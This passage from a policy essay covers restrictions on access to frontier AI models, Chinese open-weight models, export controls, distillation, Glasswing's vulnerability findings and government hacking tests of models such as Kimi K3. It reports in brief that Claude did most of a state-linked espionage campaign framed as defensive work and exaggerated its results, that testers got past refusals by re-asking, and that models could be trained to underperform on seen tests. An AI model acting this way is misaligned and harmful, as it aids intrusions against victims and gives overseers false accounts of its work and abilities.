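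China's offer also has conditions, or soon will. A commerce ministry spokesperson told the state news agency Xinhua in October that members of the World AI Cooperation Organization would get extra help with technology exports for training, technology sharing and joint rule-writing. This looks like the start of a Chinese trust tier, though a much looser one than the American one.

Beijing has its own reasons for supporting free models. The House committees quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who described its approach as combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", which means making the technology hard to switch away from. According to the committees, leading Chinese developers are running at heavy losses with help from state funds and subsidised computing. If that support ends, their next models may not be free. Users would keep the models they already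 have, unlike Anthropic's foreign customers, who lost access in June.

### American moves against Chinese models

American restrictions on Chinese models have so far focused on government use. The Defense Department and some other agencies ban them from their systems, and some state attorneys general want Congress to ban them from all government devices, according to MacCarthy. The State Department has told embassies to warn other countries about them. In July, Axios reported that the administration was weighing procurement limits and security warnings that would discourage companies from using the models without banning them outright, according to ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026).

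Officials had also considered adding several Chinese AI companies to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods and technology. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October they had not listed them for copying American models. Listing might achieve less than intended, since Z.ai has been on the list under its older name, Zhipu, and still published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 for anyone to download.

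In November the House committees recommended building an American alternative, finding out which models American organisations are running, sharing information about threats, punishing the copying of American models, and setting lasting rules with allies. The American alternative would help excluded users if it worked, since a Portuguese company, for example, could download a strong model that Washington couldn't take back.

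A ban that applied only inside the United States would mainly affect American companies. Rules for the sites that distribute models would affect foreign users more. As a milder alternative to a ban, MacCarthy proposes that cloud companies, GitHub and Hugging Face should host foreign open models only after those models pass American safety tests. In *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026), he argues for mandatory safety testing of all models, whatever their origin. But Hugging Face is an American company, so a test designed for American safety would also determine what a developer in Lagos could download from the world's main model library.

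The developer could probably find a copy elsewhere. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can reduce these risks only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of their models once they publish them. Washington would also struggle to persuade other governments to replace Chinese models with American ones, because, as MacCarthy notes, American models might be withdrawn overnight for undisclosed reasons.

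### Chinese limits on releases

Beijing could cut off access to Chinese open-weight models more effectively than Washington could, by stopping new releases. In July, Chinese officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbs on overseas access to the most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). Like Washington, the officials wanted to protect national security and keep control of advanced technology.

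The proposal that followed was milder than the July talks had suggested. On 16 October the commerce ministry (商务部, 2026) and the science ministry published a draft list of technologies whose export China would ban or restrict, including 23 in AI. The draft covers models with more than two trillion weights, according to *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), a report from the business magazine Caixin (财新网). Kimi K3 exceeds that, with 2.8 trillion, but the ministries exempted technology that is already public. Companies would automatically receive licences for future open releases almost as soon as they applied.

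Although the list is still a draft, companies must already register certain exports of listed technology with the ministry, including licences for use abroad. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases and overseas licensing by 22 October, and an account linked to state television said companies could keep selling as usual (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*).

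China's controls would be almost the opposite of those Washington imposed in June. Lutnick restricted remote use of finished models, whereas under the Chinese ministry's rules foreigners could still use a restricted model through an app, a website or an API. The controls would apply when the technology itself moves abroad, for example when a company installs a restricted model on servers in another country (ChinaTechNews, *China won't stop its AI from going global*, 2026).

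This is more reassuring for people who use DeepSeek's website than for those who want independence. Suppose a Malaysian bank wants a private copy of a three-trillion-weight model that its Chinese developer hasn't published. The developer would need a licence to install it but could sell the bank online access without one. Beijing could later cut off that access. If the developer published the model for everyone, it would get the automatic licence, so the draft gives Chinese companies a reason to keep publishing.

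Even with automatic approval, a licence is still required, and the ministry can make approval less automatic. The draft also proposes to ban exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI and to restrict technology that helps find software flaws. It isn't clear how officials would treat an open general-purpose model that is very good at both tasks.

In *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built*, Hogue-Spears expects Beijing to extend the security assessments that public AI services have needed since 2023. He thinks it would probably start with testing by trusted institutions and monitored online access. Open release would be the hardest decision, he thinks, because open models have been China's most successful way of reaching the Global South. Excluded users' best protection against losing these models is that Beijing would lose influence if it stopped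 releasing them openly.

### Distillation and chips

Chinese open models may also fall further behind the frontier. One reason is that American companies are trying to stop distillation. To distil a stronger model, a developer sends it millions of questions, collects the replies, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This lets the developer reach a given quality with much less research and computing power. Replies that show the stronger model's reasoning are especially useful, because the weaker model can learn the steps as well as the answer.

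The House committees concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted this way. They have an interest in that conclusion, and nobody outside the Chinese companies can say how much of a model's ability came from copied answers. Some of it very likely did, given the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic traced to three Chinese developers.

In October, Anthropic reported further industrial-scale attempts at distillation and introduced new defences. One, called "preserved thinking", stops users from editing a conversation's history. Zhou says this makes the model's reasoning harder to extract. Competitors can still collect ordinary answers, so these measures should slow distillation rather than end it. American companies can't block it completely without also blocking customers who ask a lot of questions.

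The other reason is that the November rule limits how much computing power Chinese companies can rent abroad. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes the government and American rivals clamping down on tactics that Chinese developers had long relied on. With fewer chips, the developers would find it harder both to train new models and to serve the customers who pay for the training.

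Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, estimates that the lag could grow to up to nine months. That would be clearly longer than two to five months, but less dramatic when compared with the longer record. Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, cited an Epoch AI estimate to the House China committee in April that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. Even at nine months, the worst forecast, excluded users would be only a little worse off than they were for most of that period.

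A nine-month lag would matter more now, because models have improved so much within a year. In early December, a user that far behind would have roughly the best public models of early March, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. A city archive translating old court records would hardly notice the lag, but a software company whose competitors use Fable 5.2 certainly would.

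## Does restricting access reduce risk?

Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by a few months, and the case for restricting access depends on that delay. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview in April so that defenders could repair flaws before attackers had an equally strong model. The US government's preference for "trusted partners" is hard to justify without the same reasoning.

### The head start

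The developer gives the model to vetted defenders, who find unknown flaws in their own code and write patches, which users install. Attackers meanwhile have only weaker tools. This head start ends when attackers get comparable ability. Another developer may publish an equally strong model, somebody may steal or copy the restricted one, or a user with an ordinary account may get past its safeguards. Attackers can then find the remaining flaws, but there are fewer of them.

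Restricting access reduces risk only if vetted defenders find flaws they would otherwise have missed and repair them before their head start runs out. Attackers must actually lack the same ability in the meantime. The repaired software must also make up a good share of what attackers want to break into, because attackers who can't get into a bank may target a hospital instead.

#### An illustrative example

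Suppose every organisation starts with the same number of undiscovered flaws. Insiders, who have the restricted model, fix 15% of their remaining flaws each month, while outsiders, who use public models, fix 5%. These rates are made up. After *t* months, insiders have fixed 1 − 0.85^*t* of their flaws and outsiders 1 − 0.95^*t*.

After three months, insiders have fixed 39% of flaws and outsiders 14%. After nine months, the figures are 77% and 37%. The gap grows for about ten months and then narrows, because insiders start to run out of flaws to fix.

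The benefit to the world as a whole depends on how many systems belong to outsiders.

| Share of systems outside | All flaws fixed after 3 months | All flaws fixed after 9 months |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 34% | 69% |
| 50% | 26% | 57% |
| 80% | 19% | 45% |

If 80% of systems are outside the trust tiers and the head start lasts three months, early access adds only 5 percentage points to the 14% that everybody would have fixed with public models. If 20% are outside and the head start lasts nine months, early access adds 32 points.

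Restricting access does harm if attackers have a comparable model from the first day. Defenders get no head start, and outsiders fix only 5% of their remaining flaws each month when they could fix up to 15%. After nine months, they would have fixed 37% of their flaws instead of up to 77%. The loss would be smaller for a town hall with one technician, which couldn't fix 15% a month with any model.

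The example also treats all flaws as equal. An attacker needs only one useful flaw, so insiders who have fixed 77% of their flaws have not prevented 77% of attacks.

### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

Anthropic says that by 22 May, it and about 50 Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated as high or critical severity. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

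Firefox offers the best comparison with a weaker model. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, which anybody could buy, found 22 flaws in the browser in two weeks. Mozilla then found and fixed 271 in a later version while testing Mythos Preview. The two searches may have involved different amounts of effort, but the second was at a disadvantage because Mozilla had already dealt with the first batch. Outsiders could still find serious flaws with the weaker model. Mozilla rated 14 of the 22 as high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025.

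In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote that it was "just not true" that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models, and complained that Anthropic would not release details. The Firefox numbers are evidence against his first point, though they come from Anthropic and one of its partners. His complaint about the lack of detail still holds for most of the programme.

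An autumn survey of partners produced much larger totals. *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports at least 129,000 verified flaws from April to July, plus 5,500 from Anthropic's own scans of open-source software. More than 33,000 of these were serious. Only some partners answered, and Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher.

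The argument that restricted access gives defenders a head start depends on how many flaws they fix, and that figure is mostly missing. Fewer than half of the partners in the survey disclosed how many flaws they had patched, Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

Some evidence suggests that organisations repair their own code quickly, as Mozilla did. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that Anthropic has repaired its own systems on a large scale. In the spring, businesses using Claude Security with Opus 4.7, a public model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. None of these figures comes with a count of the flaws still open, so they can't be turned into a monthly rate.

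#### The open-source backlog

Open-source software is the one area where outsiders can follow the repairs. Anthropic scans it, reports flaws to the maintainers (the people who look after each project, often volunteers), and publishes running totals on a dashboard. The May figures below come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list. The November figures come from the dashboard, last updated on 2 November (Anthropic, 2026).

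| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reports without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 650 flaws a month, maintainers patched about 100, and the backlog tripled. Maintainers patched roughly 3% of the waiting reports each month, a slower rate than that of the outsiders in the illustrative example. At 3% a month, maintainers would repair about a quarter of the flaws during a nine-month head start.

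The real fix rate is probably somewhat higher. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without an independent check, and some of those will turn out not to be flaws. Some maintainers also fix problems without announcing it.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) criticizes Glasswing using a lower number, 217 fixes among nearly 38,000 findings. The German site KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that 217 counts only the findings marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, while 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a repair, whether or not they replied to the report. The larger figure is the right one for judging a head start. VulnCheck also compares fixes with all the findings, most of which nobody has reported to a maintainer yet. It sells data on software flaws, which may explain the tone, but 629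 out of 5,087 is also a low share.

The shortage is mainly of people to check and fix flaws. In May, Anthropic said that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Checking the reports also takes time. According to KIberblick, Daniel Stenberg, who runs the widely used data-transfer tool curl, spent hours on five findings that the Mythos report called confirmed, and only one low-severity flaw remained. Curl rejected 19 of a later batch of 34 published reports, according to VulnCheck.

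Anthropic's dashboard gives a much higher success rate of 94.2%, but only for the 6,376 findings that outside security firms have reviewed, about 17% of the total. Those successes include real flaws that somebody had already reported and ones the maintainer is unlikely to fix.

Giving more organisations the model would therefore do little for open-source software without more people to check and fix the flaws it finds. Anthropic seems to have reached the same conclusion. In June it said it would steadily shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and getting the patches installed. From January 2027 it also plans a 30-day disclosure period for serious flaws, compared with the industry's usual 90 days. A shorter deadline makes sense if attackers are likely to find the same flaws soon anyway, but it gives less time to maintainers who are already behind.

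There is some evidence that other people are finding the same flaws as Anthropic. VulnCheck counted two duplicates in Anthropic's ledger in September and 1,670 in November. Anthropic updates the ledger in large batches, so part of the increase may be due to the timing of updates. If the rest is real, other people, possibly including attackers, can already find some of the flaws Anthropic found.

Attackers have so far made little use of the flaws. VulnCheck credits 442 published flaws to Anthropic and knows of two that attackers have exploited. This does not prove that the head start is working, because attackers have always ignored most flaws. Todd cites an earlier VulnCheck report in which attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI, about the same rate as for flaws in general.

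### How long the head start lasts

In June, Anthropic expected other developers to match Mythos Preview within six to 12 months. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, measured this delay for open-weight models. It compared them with older closed models on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and on simulated networks that a model has to break into step by step.

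GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. It matched Opus 4.5, from the previous November, on the simulated networks. AISI concluded that open models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

Low costs make the shorter gap matter more. A full run at a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model didn't get as far. AISI's testers met few refusals and got past them by asking again.

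AISI cautioned that the closed models GLM-5.2 had caught up with all came out before April, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. It did not claim that open models would repeat those jumps as quickly.

#### The Kimi K3 test

The first good evidence on whether restricting access reduces risk came from the joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 in July. CAISI (2026) reports two tests.

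One was ExploitBench, which tests how well models write attacks against known flaws in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 never produced the most serious kind of attack, which the best closed models did for about half of the 41 flaws.

The other was a simulated company network called The Last Ones. It has about 20 machines, and a model must complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two strongest closed models finished in six and seven.

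Both tests have limits. ExploitBench has only 41 tasks, and the institutes could run only a selection of their usual tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. The simulated network has no defenders and was built with a way through, and the model starts with a foothold inside. The American models also ran without their usual safeguards.

A second test, by the security company Irregular, supports the same conclusion. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that the model was much more reliable over long attacks than earlier open models but produced no verified solutions on a harder set of problems.

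The length of the head start therefore depends on what counts as comparable ability. Mythos Preview completed the simulated network attack in April. Less than four months later, by the end of July, anyone with enough chips could download and run a model that had done it once in ten attempts. That success rate may well be enough for a criminal gang, since it can easily try again. For attacks on a well-defended target like Chrome, the July test still showed a large lead.

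Outsiders are especially at risk. CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone gives it initial access. Many clinics and town halls have similar networks, and most are not Glasswing partners.

The July results may also no longer reflect the current gap between open and closed models. Some open models released since then may well be better at hacking than Kimi K3, and the closed models have improved too.

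#### Attackers with ordinary accounts

Attackers don't always have to wait for an open model. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group, which it linked to the Chinese state with high confidence, using Claude to spy on about 30 organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the operation as the first reported case of a largely autonomous cyberattack at scale outside a laboratory. The operators used commercial accounts and presented the work to Claude as defensive security. Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the hands-on work, but it exaggerated its results, so the humans had to check them. A small number of the break-ins succeeded.

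Anthropic did not offer Claude in China at the time, so its country rules had not kept the group out. The case shows that ordinary account checks can fail. It is weaker evidence about the checks on organisations that apply for Mythos, because the group used a public model that needed no special approval.

Anthropic's safeguards seem to have improved since then. In a test of 50 multi-stage attack tasks described by The Hacker News, Claude Opus 5.5 refused all 50 at the first request from an ordinary user. Users at the lowest vetted level were blocked on 46 tasks, and users at the next level on none. This is good evidence that the tiers keep ordinary customers from the strongest abilities, but weaker evidence that they stop determined attackers, who look for ways around the filters, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5 in June.

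Some attackers may not have needed American models. James Lewis argues in a CEPA article that at least four other countries have hacking abilities equal or close to those of the United States, and that China has announced two or three programmes with effects like those of Mythos. He offers no test results, and the announcements do not prove that the programmes work. If he is right, restricting access has given defenders no head start against the most capable governments, though it could still help against criminals and weaker states.

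Restrictions on customers also do not prevent accidents inside the developers, such as the Hugging Face break-in. Woodward and Rogoyski think that much of the near-term danger comes from how companies contain and deploy their models, and that regulators pay too little attention to this.

### Attack, defence and the people outside

The political scientist Rebecca Slayton argued in 2017 that the balance between attackers and defenders in cyberspace depends on what it costs each side to build and manage a capable organisation, and that those costs differ a lot from one organisation to another. She considered it too simple to assume, as many people do, that attackers have the advantage because they need one way in while defenders have to guard everything.

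AI makes both attack and defence easier. Skilled labour used to limit how many attacks a group could run, but a rented model now does much of that work. In 2025 Google's Big Sleep system helped defenders by finding a critical flaw in SQLite, a database engine, that only attackers knew about, in time for a patch. IBM's 2024 survey found that organisations making heavy use of AI in security lost over $2 million less per breach on average, although such organisations probably differ in other ways. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has also noted that attacks by current models are fairly easy to detect.

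Well-run organisations may therefore come out ahead. In a 2025 paper that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, Murphy and Stone look at the ones that probably won't, which they call trailing-edge organisations. These run old systems on small budgets and face better-equipped attackers without being able to use AI defences. Woodward and Rogoyski apply this idea to countries. A state is on the trailing edge if its enemies can get frontier models and its defenders can't, even if its engineers are excellent.

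The strongest objection to restricting access is that excluded defenders face the same attackers as everybody else, but with worse tools. In July, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, Mistral and other companies argued in a joint statement in favour of open-weight models that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. Most signatories gain from open models in some way. The leading developers of closed models, which did not sign the first version, have the opposite interest.

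#### Patches travel further than models

Defenders of restriction reply that outsiders can benefit from the model without having access to it. When a partner fixes a widely used program, everyone who installs the update is safer. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library used by billions of devices, that would have let an attacker convincingly fake a bank's website. The maintainers have patched it, and a bank in Accra that uses the library can install the fix for free.

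Anthropic's list of published findings also includes a serious flaw in DHIS2, the software many African and Asian health ministries use to keep their national health statistics. Those ministries would probably not be among the first to get access to Mythos.

The effect can be large. In the illustrative example, if half of the flaws in outsiders' systems are in software that insiders repair, and outsiders install every update, outsiders fix 57% of their flaws within nine months. They would fix 37% if they had to find every flaw themselves.

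Many outsiders don't install every update. Anthropic notes that much of the real-world harm from hacking comes from flaws that are already public but that only some users have patched. Attackers can also study a patch to find the flaw it fixes, and AI models can help them turn that knowledge into an attack faster. Glasswing could therefore make outsiders who are slow to update less safe for a while.

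Patches also do not help with software that only one organisation uses, such as a ministry's own tax system. The ministry needs either access to the model or a security company that has access.

The reply works well for browsers, operating systems and common libraries, and it supports Anthropic's decision to begin with the companies that make them. It weakens over time, because once a criminal can download a model close to the restricted one, keeping the restricted one from a vetted hospital supplier protects almost no one. Lewis thinks a larger problem than access is that the United States has no safety requirements for software like those for cars. He wants the federal government to require the use of AI tools to improve software and network security.

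### Three earlier attempts to withhold technology

The United States has tried to keep powerful technologies from foreigners before. Woodward and Rogoyski discuss three cases, which turned out quite differently.

In the 1990s the American government classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export, because it didn't want adversaries to have communications it couldn't read. Software companies sold weakened versions abroad. The controls probably slowed the spread of strong encryption in ordinary products for a few years. But the mathematics was already published, programmers abroad wrote their own versions, and American companies complained about losing sales. By 2000 the government had removed most of the rules.

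In 2015, after the export policy had ended, researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export-strength encryption keys and that an attacker could trick some browsers into using them. This exposed American users as well as foreign ones.

**Satellite navigation.** While the US government was still degrading the civilian GPS signal, users found ways around it, and even the US Coast Guard broadcast corrections that removed most of the error for ships. Europe built Galileo as a substitute for GPS, Russia revived GLONASS and China built BeiDou, together costing tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski think American promises about AI are even harder to believe than those about GPS, because the models belong to private companies with duties to shareholders and creditors as well as to their government.

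From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies used a committee called COCOM to coordinate their restrictions on exports of machines and blueprints to the Soviet bloc. The Soviet Union got around the restrictions by copying Western computers, stealing designs and sometimes finding a willing seller. A subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba, for example, supplied milling machines that American officials said had helped to make Soviet submarines quieter. But relying on copies kept the Soviet computer industry behind the West. COCOM probably contributed to this lag, though central planning would have held the industry back anyway.

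COCOM lasted longest, I think because it had features that today's model restrictions lack. It covered physical goods that few countries could make, and the allies decided together what to withhold, whereas in June 2026 the allies were among those cut off.

Encryption is the closest comparison for open-weight models, because copies cost almost nothing to make and can't be recalled. A closed model is more like the GPS signal, because its owner can switch it off, which leads other countries to pay for substitutes. But Galileo, Europe's substitute for GPS, took well over a decade to build, while a company that loses Claude can download a substitute the same day. Withholding a model probably delays others for less time than degrading GPS did, and the users who leave are harder to win back.

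### Chip controls are a separate question

Whether chip controls have held back Chinese AI and whether vetting customers works are separate questions, and a government could sensibly keep one policy and drop the other.

Chip controls could extend the head start that restricted access provides. If a chip shortage delays the next strong Chinese open model, defenders everywhere get more time. In the illustrative example, a delay of nine months instead of three would let insiders fix twice as many flaws, so chip controls might do more for Glasswing's purpose than any rule about who may use Mythos.

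It is hard to tell whether the controls cause such a delay, because nobody can observe how the Chinese industry would have developed with unlimited Nvidia chips. Open models' lag on hacking tasks shrank from 6–10 months to 4–7 months while the controls were in force. The controls may have failed, or they may have spurred competitors on, as Lewis warns misapplied controls can do in general. They may also have slowed Chinese developers, who then made up the lost ground by copying American models' answers.

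The November limits on renting chips abroad may provide a better test, because they close a route that Chinese developers were using heavily. If the lag grows in 2027, the likely reasons will include a shortage of computing power and Anthropic's new defences against distillation, and it will be difficult to separate their effects.

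## Proposals for access that outsiders could rely on

Whether or not restrictions slow attackers down, foreign users need to know if the access they have today will last. Several designs would give them some assurance. Four questions help compare them: who decides, on what published criteria, whether access can end overnight, and what the supplier (the AI developer and its government) gains. The last question matters because a supplier is unlikely to keep a promise that brings it nothing.

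| Design | Who decides | Published criteria | Can access end overnight? | What the supplier gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 trusted partners | Washington | None | Yes | Stronger allied defences, and bargaining power |
| Technical thresholds with named exceptions | BIS, by public rule | A test score or training computation, plus a country list | Less easily, because BIS has to change a public rule | Customers who can plan ahead |
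| Guarantee of continuity | The American government, by agreement with others | The terms of the agreement | Only if Washington breaks its word | Customers who commit for years |
| Closed model hosted abroad | The developer and both governments | Security standards for the host | Depends on who holds the keys | Sites, electricity and investment |
| Warnings and patches | Whoever finds the flaw, with national cyber agencies | Which software is affected, and how badly | Warnings can stop, but installed patches stay | Fewer hijacked machines abroad |

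### The G7 plan for trusted partners

Three days after Washington took Anthropic's models offline, G7 leaders met at Evian and began discussing a way around the ban. The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models* reports that, according to diplomats who spoke to Reuters, several delegations raised the idea of access for "trusted partners", mainly with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at the opening dinner. One diplomat said the partners could be countries or companies.

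Trusted partners could be countries or companies. If Canada were a trusted partner, every Canadian hospital would qualify without applying, but Anthropic would have to work out which of its users were Canadian, and in June it could not check nationality. If the partners were companies, Anthropic would only need a list of accounts, but each hospital would have to get onto the list. Lutnick took the second approach in his letter of 26 June, and only for American organisations.

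The G7 leaders ended their summit with a joint statement promising closer cooperation on AI. *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (B.T., 2026), a Danish report, notes that the G7 has no formal powers and mostly coordinates its members' policies. At a closed lunch, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led alliance to set AI rules. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Canada backed the idea but no binding agreement came of it.

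The plan lost its urgency when the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. Trump's executive order and the unpublished August framework still use the phrase "trusted partners", but no government has published a list of foreign members or a way to join. ENISA got Mythos 5 in September by negotiating with Anthropic, which is roughly what it would have had to do without the G7.

### Published thresholds and named exceptions

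Under this design, BIS would publish a rule saying which models need a licence and which countries' users are exempt. A foreign company could read the rule before building a product on an American model. BIS has experience writing such a rule, since the Diffusion Rule did this for model weights, using a training computation threshold.

Training computation is a crude way to measure danger because developers keep getting more ability out of the same amount. A test of what the model can do would be better, and Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that such a test is most feasible for hacking. A model either exploits a given flaw or it doesn't, whereas experts still disagree about how to measure whether a model could help somebody build a biological weapon. Trump's June order directs the NSA to develop this kind of test for hacking, but the test is classified.

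Some secrecy is reasonable, because developers could train a model to do badly on tasks they had seen, and attackers would learn which skills worry officials most. But the government could publish the threshold and keep the tasks secret. For example, it could say that it will control any model that takes over a simulated company network, unaided, in more than half of its attempts. The American and British institutes published that kind of figure for Kimi K3 in July without revealing anything important.

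Any fixed level would quickly go out of date, judging by how soon Kimi K3 completed the simulated attack after Mythos Preview did. A sensible rule would lapse automatically when an open-weight model reached the same level. The Diffusion Rule had a version of this provision.

A public rule doesn't prevent sudden changes. BIS issued its November chip rule without prior notice and comment, although it gave data centres that already had Chinese customers 90 days to get a licence, which is more time than Anthropic's customers had in June.

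### Guarantees of continuity

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that customers seek contracts that promise notice before the service ends, where they can get them, but a contract can't protect anyone from a government order. If a German insurer's contract had promised three months' notice, Anthropic would still have had to switch off Fable 5 on 12 June or risk criminal penalties. At most, the contract could have given the insurer a refund, access to an older model and help with moving its software.

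The promise therefore has to come from the government that can order access restricted. Woodward and Rogoyski want dependent states to seek standing assurances like those for energy and defence supplies: published criteria for any restriction, consultation beforehand, exemptions for allies, and remedies if things go wrong. They also suggest writing enforceable guarantees into the packages of chips, cloud services and models that Washington is promoting abroad.

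A treaty would be the strongest guarantee of access, but it would need a two-thirds vote in the US Senate. An ordinary executive agreement is much easier to make but also easier for the next president to drop. Either would almost certainly contain an exception for national security, which is the reason Lutnick gave in June.

The energy comparison also shows why promises aren't enough. After the oil embargo of 1973, importing countries set up the International Energy Agency, whose members agree to help each other in an emergency and must hold stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports. The AI equivalent of those stocks would be an open-weight model on local servers, ready to take over. Woodward and Rogoyski add that important organisations should have at least two independent suppliers, preferably one from each producer state. They point out that the US government gives its own national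 security agencies similar advice. A presidential memorandum of 5 June, issued a week before the government gave foreign customers a strong reason to diversify, tells those agencies to use models from diverse suppliers and keep control of their own systems.

A more modest guarantee would cover only how access is cut off. When the US Treasury imposes sanctions on a company, it often issues a temporary licence that lets customers finish their business with that company. The Commerce Department could promise similar temporary licences to verified hospitals, utilities and government agencies whenever it restricts a model already in use.

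### Closed models hosted abroad

Developers could also host their closed models in a partner country's data centres. This would keep sensitive data under local law, but it would protect the partner from a cut-off only if the partner could run the model without the developer's help. The June order would have applied to a model that Anthropic ran from a data centre in Abu Dhabi just as it did to one in Virginia.

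For real protection, the partner would need a copy of the weights, probably encrypted, and some way of getting the key. The software industry has a similar arrangement called escrow, in which a neutral third party holds a program's source code and releases it to the customer if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops supporting the product. A government could negotiate escrow for an AI model, with the key released only if the service stops for reasons other than the customer's misconduct. The copy would not improve after that, but it would keep a tax office running for a year or two while the office found a replacement.

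Developers have good reasons to refuse. Their weights are their most valuable property, and someone who stole them from a ministry's servers could remove the safeguards and keep using the model indefinitely. The host would need security close to the developer's own, which few governments could provide. The US government would also have to agree, because BIS could block a particular transfer with another private letter.

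This design probably suits public models that are a generation old, because their theft would do less damage, but using it for a model like Mythos 5.2 would be reckless.

### Warnings and patches without the model

A country without access to Mythos can still benefit from the software flaws found with it. Partners already send patches to everyone who uses their software, so the country is mostly at a disadvantage before a patch exists or is installed. During that time, a government that knows about the flaw can take exposed systems offline, watch for attacks and prepare its technicians.

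The hard part is deciding whom to warn. If a warning went to 190 governments, several would use it to attack the others, so the finders currently tell very few, as they did with the weakened cryptography.

For most flaws, exposure is a better criterion than trust for deciding whom to tell first. When Anthropic finds a bug in DHIS2, the health-statistics software, the ministries that run it need to hear first, whatever the US thinks of their governments. Almost everyone is exposed to flaws in common software such as browsers, so the only safe course is to fix them quietly and then publish the fixes everywhere at once.

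Woodward and Rogoyski propose reporting rules for AI-enabled attacks, secure channels for sharing attackers' methods, and legal protection for developers who disclose incidents. At present, defenders depend on what a single company chooses to publish. These measures pose little risk to the supplier because they give outsiders no new capability to misuse. The supplier also gains, because criminals often attack American companies from hijacked machines in other countries.

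### What a guarantee costs the supplier

The strongest objection to binding guarantees is that suppliers share dangerous models only because they can withdraw access. Anthropic can give Mythos to a foreign power company partly because it can close the account the same day if the company misuses it. If Washington had promised to keep foreign partners connected, it would probably have admitted fewer of them or limited the programme to American organisations. A guarantee could therefore give outsiders very reliable access to a worse model.

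The usual reply is that customers leave unreliable suppliers, as Europe did when it built Galileo. Woodward and Rogoyski write, "Coercion invites exit", and add that repeated coercion speeds it up. This argument is more convincing for governments than for ordinary businesses, because price and customisation explain most of the measured move to open-weight models so far. But it is possible to estimate when a cautious customer would leave.

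Suppose, using invented figures, that a hospital group gets $1 million a year more value from Claude than from the best open alternative. A cut-off would cost it $6 million in disrupted work without notice, or $2 million with 90 days' notice. The group's expected yearly loss is that cost multiplied by the chance of a cut-off that year, so Claude is worth keeping only while the expected loss is below $1 million. The group should therefore leave once it thinks the yearly chance is above one in six if it would get no notice, or above one in two if it would get 90 days.

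Giving notice therefore keeps many customers even if the government never gives up its power to restrict a model. The government could promise notice only for public models with full safeguards, where a sudden ban protects little because comparable open models exist. It could keep the right to suspend models like Mythos immediately, provided it gives reasons afterwards. In June it did nearly the reverse, letting Mythos 5 return before Fable 5.

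On the supplier's side, officials would also be the ones giving something up under a guarantee. Anthropic would probably sign one willingly, since it wants to keep selling abroad and foreign customers provide a growing share of its industry's revenue.

The Commerce Department has kept the power to repeat what it did in June, and a customer can't build a ten-year health-records system on the hope that it won't. Some people think no guarantee is needed because June was an aberration that officials corrected within three weeks, but Woodward and Rogoyski are probably right that governments tend to reuse powers that have worked.

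### Paris, Bridgetown and Beijing

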